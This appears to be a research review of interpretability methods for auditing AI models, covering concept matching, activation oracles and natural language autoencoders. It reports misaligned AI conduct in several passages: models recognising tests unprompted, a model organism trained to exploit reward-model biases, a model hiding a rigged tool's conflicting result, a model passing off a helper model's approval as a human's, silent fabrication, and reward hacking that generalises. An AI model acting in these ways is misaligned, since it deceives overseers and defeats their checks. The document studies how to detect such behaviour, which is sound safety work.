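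*R*(*q*, *x*) = Σ *e*^(−|*D*(*q*, *r*) − *D*(*x*, *y*)|) *C*(*r*, *y*) / (*n* − 1)

The sum covers all pairs of other concepts *r* and *y*, so a pair gains strength if its two concepts are at similar distances from other concepts that are also being paired. It loses strength if either concept is strongly linked to another concept.

In simulations with 0.3% noise, the program matched every concept correctly less than half the time with three concepts, but 74% of the time with five and 92% with fifteen. Extra concepts help because they make each position more distinctive. But doubling the noise to 0.6% cut the success rate for fifteen concepts to 17%, and people and models surely differ by much more than that.

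Goldstone and Rogosky respond to holism by arguing that concepts can correspond without being identical. Joan may think that mushrooms grow from spores and John that they grow from seeds, but his *mushroom* still corresponds to hers if none of his other concepts fills the same role better. They acknowledge that matching the two concepts doesn't reveal what either one means.

### How a perfect match can reverse approval

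Suppose that both people and a model place *help*, *praise*, *blame* and *harm* at the corners of a rectangle. The short sides, *help*–*praise* and *harm*–*blame*, are 3 units long. The long sides, *help*–*harm* and *praise*–*blame*, are 4, and the diagonals are 5.

The correct pairing preserves all six distances, but so does a pairing that swaps *help* with *harm* and *praise* with *blame*. The distance of 3 between *help* and *praise* becomes the distance between *harm* and *blame*, which is also 3, and the other distances match too. An auditor who chose this pairing would get a perfect score and still mistake approval for disapproval.

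Goldstone and Rogosky describe a case that looks just as ambiguous, in which two concepts have the same set of distances to all the others. Their program can still tell the two apart because the other concepts are distinguishable, and matching those helps to match the rest. This can't work for the rectangle because the whole figure is symmetrical.

A fifth concept can break the symmetry. Suppose that *punish* is 1.4 units from *blame*, 2.2 from *harm*, 3.2 from *praise* and 3.6 from *help*. Only the correct pairing now preserves all ten distances, and the swapped pairing changes four of them by more than a unit each.

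This works only if the model also places *punish* closer to one side. If *punish* were equally far from *help* and *harm*, and from *praise* and *blame*, the correct and swapped pairings would fit the human distances equally well. Adding thousands of concepts for animals and furniture wouldn't distinguish them if each new concept were also equally far from both words in each pair.

Evidence from outside the system could also settle which pairing is correct. If an intervention showed which state was *help*, only one of the rectangle's perfect pairings would remain. Goldstone and Rogosky found a similar effect in their simulations. With fifteen concepts and 0.6% noise, the program got 31% of the pairs right without help. Giving it one correct pair raised this well above 35.6%, the most it could have reached if the help had affected only that pair.

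### Large vocabularies and small mistakes

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) tested the method on real data. They made one set of concept vectors each from text, images and audio, based on which things tend to occur together. They then created pairings with known numbers of mistakes and checked whether the more accurate pairings preserved similarities better.

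For text and images, the correlation between accuracy and this score was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. A learner could therefore, in principle, work out which words go with which kinds of object without seeing any labelled pictures. This partly answers Quine's puzzle about "gavagai", since the word's relations to other words narrow down its meaning. But most of the image vectors came from human annotations of what the pictures showed, so people had already divided the images into concepts.

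A matching can also score high and still contain mistakes. Swapping two concepts from different groups, such as *pear* and *violin*, lowered the score by 1.31% on average, while swapping two from the same group, such as *pear* and *apple*, lowered it by only 0.16%. Some wrong pairings scored higher than the correct one. The mistakes that worry an auditor are likely to be between related concepts, such as *persuade* and *manipulate*, so the overall score is a poor guide to whether a particular pair is right.

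### Are models converging on the same structure?

Structural matching would be more promising if capable systems tended to develop the same structure. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture that they do in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that an image of a cat and the sentence "a cat is asleep" are two views of the same world, so models trained on images and models trained on text should come to represent it in similar ways. They found that as vision and language models grow, their representations become more similar in which items are close together and which are far apart.

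*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of this agreement could come from the size of the models. Unrelated vectors look more similar when they have many dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items so that each image was compared with the wrong caption, and recorded the scores that arose by chance. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, then

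calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. For example, an observed score of 0.40 becomes 0.37 if τ is 0.05, but only 0.14 if τ is 0.30.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities among the items at once. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. Another measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours two models share, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but that there is little evidence they converge on the distances between items.

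Shared neighbours are weaker evidence for a pairing than shared distances. In the example with *punish*, suppose people and the model agreed only on each concept's nearest neighbour. An auditor could still separate *help* and *praise* from the other three, but couldn't tell *help* from *praise*, because each is the other's nearest neighbour and neither is the nearest neighbour of any other concept.

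The dispute about distances is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in scale and in what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the best score over many layers can remove the trend. If so, the trend's disappearance isn't good evidence that models fail to converge on an overall structure.

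Models can be highly similar without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA score of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. The scores don't establish that explanation, since trained models could be similar for different reasons from untrained ones, but they do show that a high CKA score is not enough to establish shared concepts.

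Researchers also disagree about what the models would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on this question. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a model's representations can't converge to events in the world, because events are not representations. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the convergence hypothesis also needs a stronger account of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Otherwise researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared representation. An auditor doesn't need to settle what models converge on, but this last objection applies to the *harm* state, because harm and violent language may occur together in every test the auditor runs.

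### Translation without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went beyond measuring similarity in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* and built a translator between embedding models. They trained it without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. The translator converts vectors from each model into a shared space, and from there into the other model's space. They trained it to produce vectors that are hard to distinguish from the second model's real ones, that return to their starting point when translated back, and that have the same distances between them as the original vectors.

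For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones. This is strong evidence that the models share enough structure for matching without labels. It also suggests that large collections of real texts are much less symmetrical than the rectangle.

But the translation is between two models trained on human writing, and people's concepts aren't available as millions of vectors. An average similarity of 0.92 is also compatible with mistakes like swapping *apple* and *pear*. If both models' concepts of *harm* excluded animals, the translator could match their states perfectly and an auditor still wouldn't discover the omission.

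### Comparing models with people

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models with people directly in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", asked for the word, and recorded the activations that produced its answer. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, the model gave the exact word about 89% of the time.

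The similarities between these activations predicted many human judgments. People had rated the items in a category on some feature, such as the speed of animals. The model's predictions correlated with these ratings at above 0.5 in 48 of 52 cases, with a median correlation of 0.82. The activations also placed about 91% of the objects in the category people had chosen for them.

The match was weaker when people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model made the same choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would match 33.3% of the time, and because people don't always agree with each other, the highest achievable score is about 67.7%. The model did worst when people seemed to rely on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues compare this with people blind from birth, who learn about colour mainly by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from sighted people's.

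*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, used classic psychology experiments on categories such as birds and furniture. The models' groupings broadly matched the human ones, but they poorly captured people's judgements of how typical each member is, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues suggest that models compress information more aggressively, while people keep distinctions that are useful in context. This result looks less favourable than Xu and colleagues' predictions of ratings, perhaps partly because Shani and colleagues used the models' input vectors, which contain no information about context.

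Weak knowledge of typicality would do the most damage in borderline cases of *harm*, which matter more to an auditor than the easy, central ones. Xu and colleagues mostly studied everyday objects, so their results provide little evidence about *harm*, *consent* or *deception*. They also knew in advance which activation belonged to which human concept. They note that a model may not draw on these representations when it writes text normally.

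Two systems with similar structure may still work differently. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers comparing brains with neural networks have drawn wrong conclusions about mechanisms from similarity scores. Two models could arrange the concepts *help* and *harm* identically even if one used them to protect people and the other used them to hurt people.

### Concepts without a human word

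All of these comparisons start from concepts that people already have. A model may also have concepts that no human word expresses, and pairing a state that represents one of them with the closest word would mislabel it.

The Chinese tokens in Qwen's readouts are a mild case. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* calls them "interpretative meta-tokens" because they seem to describe what the model is doing with a sentence. The four tokens are "this sentence" and three ways of asking what something means. They appeared after lines of verse, crossword clues and gibberish, and much less often in Wikipedia articles.

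Nanda's team tested whether these tokens matter by steering the model away from them. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun, but with steering it listed the health benefits of eggs. Over six prompts with 50 replies each, steering away from the tokens lowered the rate at which the model recognised the context by more than the comparison steering did.

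The team had chosen the prompts because the tokens were prominent there, and simply ablating the tokens had little effect. The tokens may just indicate confusion. If they stand for a step of working out what a sentence means, the concept is easy to express in English but has no single English token. Nanda suspects that other models have similar states that researchers can't name using the J-lens.

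AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is a harder case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished its preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept only those that helped another network learn to choose better moves and were poorly represented in human games.

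They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters. The players solved chess puzzles based on a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then solved new puzzles. All four improved, though with so few players, practice with unusual positions could explain part of the gain. The result still suggests that experts can learn a machine concept from examples before anyone has a word for it. Chess suits this method because players' answers can be checked against AlphaZero's moves, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check whether a person has learned a model's unfamiliar concept of fairness.

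In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose making up new words. Their method, neologism learning, adds one word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an early experiment in which the team trained a new word on very short, one-sentence answers and asked Gemma 3 4B for synonyms for it.

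One of its suggestions was "lack", which made the model terse even though the word looked like a mistake. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", the model replied in a few words, ending with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same style. The effect partly carried over to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different model.

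Hewitt calls such words "machine-only synonyms". They are a problem for any reader that outputs words, because an auditor who saw *lack* in a readout would be unlikely to think of brevity. To address this, the team puts a proposed description into a prompt and checks whether it causes the same behaviour as the new word. An auditor could check other labels the same way, with prompts as varied as possible.

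The method is also limited because researchers choose the examples they use to train the new word. The word names a pattern in those examples, and that pattern may or may not match a concept the model already used. To name a concept that nobody has noticed, researchers would first need another way to find texts that involve it.

### Would a capable model use our categories?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), gives a reason for optimism. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effect on something far away mostly takes a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure. If much of the world can be summarised this way, many kinds of learner should find the same summaries, and people's everyday concepts would often be among them.

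*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, explains how a model's concepts could fail to match human ones. In its example, an AI controls a vault that contains a diamond, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. The AI may predict very accurately what the cameras will show without having any internal state that represents "the diamond is in the vault". Its categories might be finer than ours or divide the world differently, a problem known as ontology mismatch. Somebody would then have to define the human concept in terms of the AI's categories, and several definitions could agree in every ordinary case but disagree after an unusual theft.

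Language models are a poor test of the hypothesis because they learn from human writing. They would pick up the category *tree* from our use of the word even if it weren't natural in Wentworth's sense. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. This doesn't show that AlphaZero used those concepts, but it is the kind of overlap Wentworth's view predicts. The concepts Schut and colleagues found are evidence that the overlap is incomplete.

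The hypothesis is also more plausible for some concepts than for others. Temperature is a useful summary for almost any purpose, whereas what counts as harm depends partly on what people care about. A learner that didn't share those concerns might not learn the same concept. Language models still need our concept of harm to predict what people will write. But a model could use one internal state to predict what people call harmful and another, representing a different category, to choose its own actions. Overseers who found a close match to the human concept would then have found the first state, but they still wouldn't know which category guides the model's actions.

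## Can a trained translator put internal states into sentences?

A list of a model's concepts would not show an auditor how they fit together, even if every concept had a human counterpart. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in sentences, which can express relations such as who is deceiving whom. But a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost anything, so it is harder to tell whether its description matches the activation.

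### Asking questions about an activation

Patchscopes relies on a model to interpret a kind of input it never received in training. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt addressed this with LatentQA, which trains a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, each training example combines an activation, a question and an answer. The researchers know the answer because they control the model's instructions. For example, they tell the model to talk like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation, and train the copy to answer a question about the assistant's tone.

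Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training and called the resulting readers activation oracles. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They also added a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. They insert each activation at a placeholder in the question:

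*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *v* is the activation to read and *h* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. Because *v* always enters at the same relative strength, the oracle can also read other vectors, such as the difference between two models' activations. Training took about a million examples but only 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word they had been trained never to write. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But prompting beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often answer even when they have little basis for doing so.

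### Did the answer come from the activation?

A reader that correctly names the dollar from an activation may only have worked out that the text mentioned the United States, since any language model can name the currency once it knows the country. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving an ordinary copy of the model the text instead of the activations. On six kinds of factual question, the LatentQA reader for Llama 3.1 8B and the copy given the text were both right 64% of the time on average. For Ministral 8B, the copy did better than the reader, at 68% to 61%.

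They also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. An ordinary copy that answered from the recovered text did about as well as the reader on most of the questions. The reader's scores therefore don't show that it conveyed anything beyond the input.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with details such as favourite foods and sports, and taught these facts only to the model under study. When the facts fitted the names, so that a name hinted at a country, the reader model got the country right 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they used made-up countries.

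Then they reversed the experiment and taught the made-up facts only to the reader. The reader scored between 12 and 45%, depending on the question. A faithful reader should have scored zero, because the model under study had never encountered these people. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but even those came from the reader's own knowledge.

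Activation oracles did somewhat better on a new version of the shuffled test. They got about 14% of the facts right in open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5, while untrained readers of the open models got about 5%. Since names give no clue to shuffled facts, some of this information must have come from the activations. Trained readers can evidently convey information that isn't in the text, but a high score on questions that can be answered from the text alone isn't evidence that they do.

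### Learning to describe by rebuilding

Oracles need training questions whose answers researchers already know, and such questions are hard to write for states nobody expects. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) remove the need for known answers by training two models together. The describing model receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The rebuilding model learns to reproduce the original vector from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the rebuilding model keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

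If *z* is the description of an activation *h*, and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt vector, training minimizes

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is

1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1.

Training starts with a warm-up in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and lists what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The describing model learns to write these lists from the activations, and the rebuilding model learns to produce the activations from the lists. This brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4. After the warm-up, the describing model writes descriptions without examples to copy, and the rebuilding model turns them into vectors. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely,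 while the rebuilding model learns from its errors by ordinary regression. The final scores are 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the warm-up, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. A penalty for drifting from the warmed-up model helps prevent this. The researchers checked the final descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

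### What the audits found

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit Claude models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions of its internal states mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before any plausible cue in the message. The researchers therefore suspected, and later found, training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers. They would probably have had trouble finding these examples with an oracle, because it is hard to think of what they would have asked it.

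Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. The researchers had the translator describe the model's internal state at 50 tokens from each response, and flagged the response if any description showed awareness of a test. This happened in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary, the percentages are useful only for comparison with each other.

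The most demanding test used a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on fabricated studies about the biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

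The describing model started as a copy of this model organism, so it had also learned about the fabricated studies. As in the experiment with invented people, it might have recognised a recipe with chocolate and supplied the rest itself. However, NLAs trained on a later layer still described individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias, which matches earlier evidence that this concept is absent from later layers. If the describing model had supplied the motive itself, it should probably have done so at either layer.

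### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. In their example, an NLA describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and as a decision to soften bad news. The model that rebuilds the activation from this description may need only the part about "sorry". If so, the reconstruction score would be about the same if the part about softening bad news were removed or replaced with a false claim, such as that the state is an estimate of the reader's social class. A good score therefore shows that the description picks out the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

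Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, warmed up a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5 7B on entirely implausible statements. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as normal NLAs, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a less extreme result for a similar reader by Chalnev. The reader's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

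The best evidence on the other side comes from editing descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one activation, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. Odd answers then became much more common. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may work like an extra instruction in the prompt. In that case, the added difference influences the choice, but the original activation may not be a belief about rewards.

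They make a similar objection to the evidence on test awareness. Signs of awareness in the descriptions became less common when researchers made the test prompts more realistic, but a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. That explanation fits less well with another experiment, in which the researchers steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. Signs of awareness rose and fell with the steering, although the test prompts stayed the same. The state therefore seems to be about testing, though it could represent the idea of a test rather than a belief that one is happening.

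Šekrst and Geld are right that the training reward doesn't depend on truth. That doesn't mean the descriptions are usually false, because a describing model that starts from sensible summaries may stay fairly accurate without being rewarded for accuracy.

### How many claims are false?

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description of a passage on Korean history might identify the dynasty correctly but name a king the passage never mentions. Descriptions got themes right more often than specific details. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which should have favoured true claims during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

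In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues report worse results for open models. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare each claim with the source text. For four NLAs released by Anthropic, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims. When they repeated the training on three models, a combined index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. The percentages may overstate the problem, because a claim that correctly reports something the model inferred on its own could be counted as unsupported.

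The descriptions were still informative enough that a judge that saw only a description could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. False details can help with reconstruction. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered several wrong names. The wrong names convey that the text is about someone's real name, which brings the rebuilt vector closer to the original.

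The standard reward can also miss true information. If all activations have length one, the lowest average loss for a description *z* is

2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖

where μ(*z*) is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the options, but left and right average to zero, so the loss is 2, the same as with no description at all.

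Lek and colleagues therefore developed Flow-NLA, in which the rebuilding model receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between *up* and *right*, the description "horizontal" now identifies the original as *right* and earns a reward. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
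|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness, but well over half of its claims were still unsupported. The new reward also doesn't require the claims to be true, so the improvement may not carry over to other models.

### Hidden knowledge, misleading hints and invented facts

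A reader can get many details wrong and still help an auditor. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured this more directly with three tests on Qwen3 8B.

The first test was for latent knowledge, which a model has but can't or won't report. The attributes tested were the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. The researchers removed texts that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen for each attribute in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations. With almost every wording, Qwen did better with the descriptions.

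This result is better than that of Li and colleagues' readers, because here the text alone was not enough. But the describing model had trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, and may have learned from them to guess such things. Training another copy of Qwen to write the same summaries from the text would show how much of the advantage comes from the activations.

In the test for misleading hints, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the hint to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then had to tell from the NLA description whether the hint had caused the mistake. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method helped. The activation may not contain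 information about what the model would have done without the hint.

To test for silent fabrication, the researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. The judge flagged only about 1% of transcripts without fabrication. But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

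They also found that longer training can make an NLA worse for auditing even while its reconstruction improves. All scores rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, scores for secret words and artificially inserted concepts mostly kept rising, but scores for a book's period and for the method behind a maths answer fell. Descriptions have a length limit, so details that help rebuild the vector can crowd out those an auditor needs.

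Rewarding true claims directly causes a similar problem. When a judge rewarded true claims and penalized false ones throughout training, the descriptions became vague, with phrases like "academic event or presentation announcement". Adding this reward only for the final 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate, and the descriptions lost little detail.

### Sentences compared with the J-lens

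Sentences can express relations that the J-lens misses. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that had different answers. For example, Alice lends Bob a book in one text, and Bob lends it to Alice in the other. The correct answer was roughly 3 to 11 times as likely with the right description as with the description of the paired text, compared with 2 to 3 times after the warm-up alone. These figures are averages over many kinds of question, so they don't show how well NLAs handle roles such as lender and borrower.

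The J-lens takes far less compute than an NLA, since a reading requires little more than two matrix multiplications. The reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each NLA reading also requires about 500 tokens of text, so reading every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

The J-lens is also more directly connected to the activation. It scores each word by a fixed calculation, so it may return a word that doesn't fit, but it can't make up a detail such as a king. With an NLA, nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a phrase. Oracles have a further weakness, because the question suggests what to make up. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by about 10%.

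### When to believe one sentence

In another of their audits, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and they referred to deception. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features affect an output, supported the early calculation but did not test the claim about deception. Because deception came up only at the reported number, the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. An auditor has to check each claim in a description separately, since evidence for one may not support the others.

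Agreement between readers is more convincing when they are independent. Suppose a quarter of an NLA's specific claims are true, and a second reader confirms 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. A confirmed claim then has a 73% chance of being true. A second NLA trained on the same warm-up summaries might repeat many of the same mistakes. If it still confirmed 80% of the true claims but also half of the false ones, the chance would be only 35%. A linear probe or the J-lens would be a better second reader, because neither is trained on those summaries.

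Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the claim and checking whether the rebuilt vector changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors. For the rigged tool, the auditor could change "hiding the result" to "reporting the result" and see whether the model now mentions the conflict. Making the same edit to an unrelated description would be a useful control, since the edit might make the model more forthcoming in any situation. A failed edit proves little, because changing *rabbit* to *mouse* in a description altered Claude's rhyme only about half the time.

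To measure how often a reader is wrong, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Model organisms, which are trained to have a known motive, provide such cases for motives. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) generates stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so that the correct content of every activation is known exactly. In tests with known answers, current readers are fairly faithful about themes but not about individual claims. An auditor who suspects a hidden goal in a production model can't check the reader's output this way, and an error rate measured on easier cases may understate how often the reader is wrong about the model's reasoning.

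## Can concept readings reveal goals and values?

Gurnee and colleagues describe two audits in which the J-lens gave some of the same words for opposite situations. In one, an auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team. The readout filled with *fake*, *fraud* and *injection*, and the model left the results out of its answer, apparently because it had recognized the trick. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 had a helper model approve one of its own actions, then used the approval as if it came from a human. *Fake* and *fraud* appeared again as it wrote the message. An overseer who saw only these words couldn't tell whether a model was deceiving someone or had detected a deception.

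A reader that recovers roles could show who is deceiving whom, but not whether the model intends the deception, merely expects it, or has decided against it.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A propositional attitude is a stance, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition. Believing that it is hot outside and wanting it to be hot outside involve the same proposition but lead to different behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that overseers need to recover both the proposition and the attitude. With only the concepts *kill* and *humans*, they couldn't tell "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". Even with the whole proposition, they couldn't tell whether the model believes it, has it as a goal, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. For example, a model that believes banks often refuse loans to some group may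 be right, but a model that has those refusals as its goal is discriminating.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term target, meaning a system that records another system's attitudes over time. A simple log for a chess program might look like this:

- Goal: win this game
- Judgement, 80% confident: moving the queen to f8 wins
- Goal: move the queen to f8
- Action: queen to f8

Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder can resemble such a log, but training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they use the word "goal" correctly. Chalmers would also like a log to link each attitude to the ones that produced it. An auditor would need those links to tell which goals serve other goals. In chess, for example, the goal of moving the queen only serves the goal of winning, and should disappear if another move looks better.

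No log could be complete, since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests, among other options, logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, which a network would encode in its activations, and leaving out dispositions stored in the weights. That makes the task manageable but omits much of what an auditor wants to know. For example, a model that would take over a company's accounts given the chance may have no active attitudes related to that goal while it edits a recipe.

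### Why goals are harder to read than beliefs

Evidence about what a state represents comes from what the state correlates with and what it causes, which Chalmers calls information and use. A network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves provides both. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This alone doesn't show that the network worked out the board, because the probes might have computed it from the moves. But when the researchers edited the state for a square from black to white, the network made moves that suited the edited board. The network therefore has something like a belief about the square.

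Researchers could train those probes because they could check the board directly. They can't check a model's goals this way, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals without independent information about what those goals are.

Goals also differ from beliefs in that a belief-like state should follow the facts, while a goal-like state shows up in what the system does about them. For example, if a thermostat is set to 70 degrees in a room at 60, opening a window changes its temperature reading, but its setting stays at 70 and keeps the heating on.

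A system's behavior depends on both its goals and its beliefs. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon might want to prevent harm, or it might want to look harmless and believe that someone is testing it. Both explanations predict the refusal, and they predict different behavior only when the model believes that nobody is watching.

It is also uncertain whether language models have goals in the full sense. Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires require both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for the representations but consider the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. Models' play in games suggests that they can plan, but a goal would be the best explanation of their outputs only if those outputs were stable enough. Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by using a broader notion of goals that doesn't require a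 mind and that even a thermostat satisfies. That notion is enough for auditing, but stability still matters, because auditors can predict very little from a goal that appears or disappears depending on how a prompt is worded.

### Deception words in ordinary coding tasks

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on a model organism built by MacDiarmid and colleagues. MacDiarmid's team first trained a model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments, where it learned to cheat often and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training later fixed its behaviour in chats but not in agentic coding.

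Gurnee and colleagues compared these three checkpoints with a clean baseline on 40 ordinary coding prompts, counting how often words such as *fake*, *trick*, *secretly* and *hidden* ranked in the top ten at the start of the reply. One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on. When the researchers made the reply start with "I", the clean model's readout at that word contained *code*, *request* and *prompt*. In the other three checkpoints, *fake*, *secretly* and *fraud* dominated. Across all 40 prompts, the baseline showed almost no deception words at that position.

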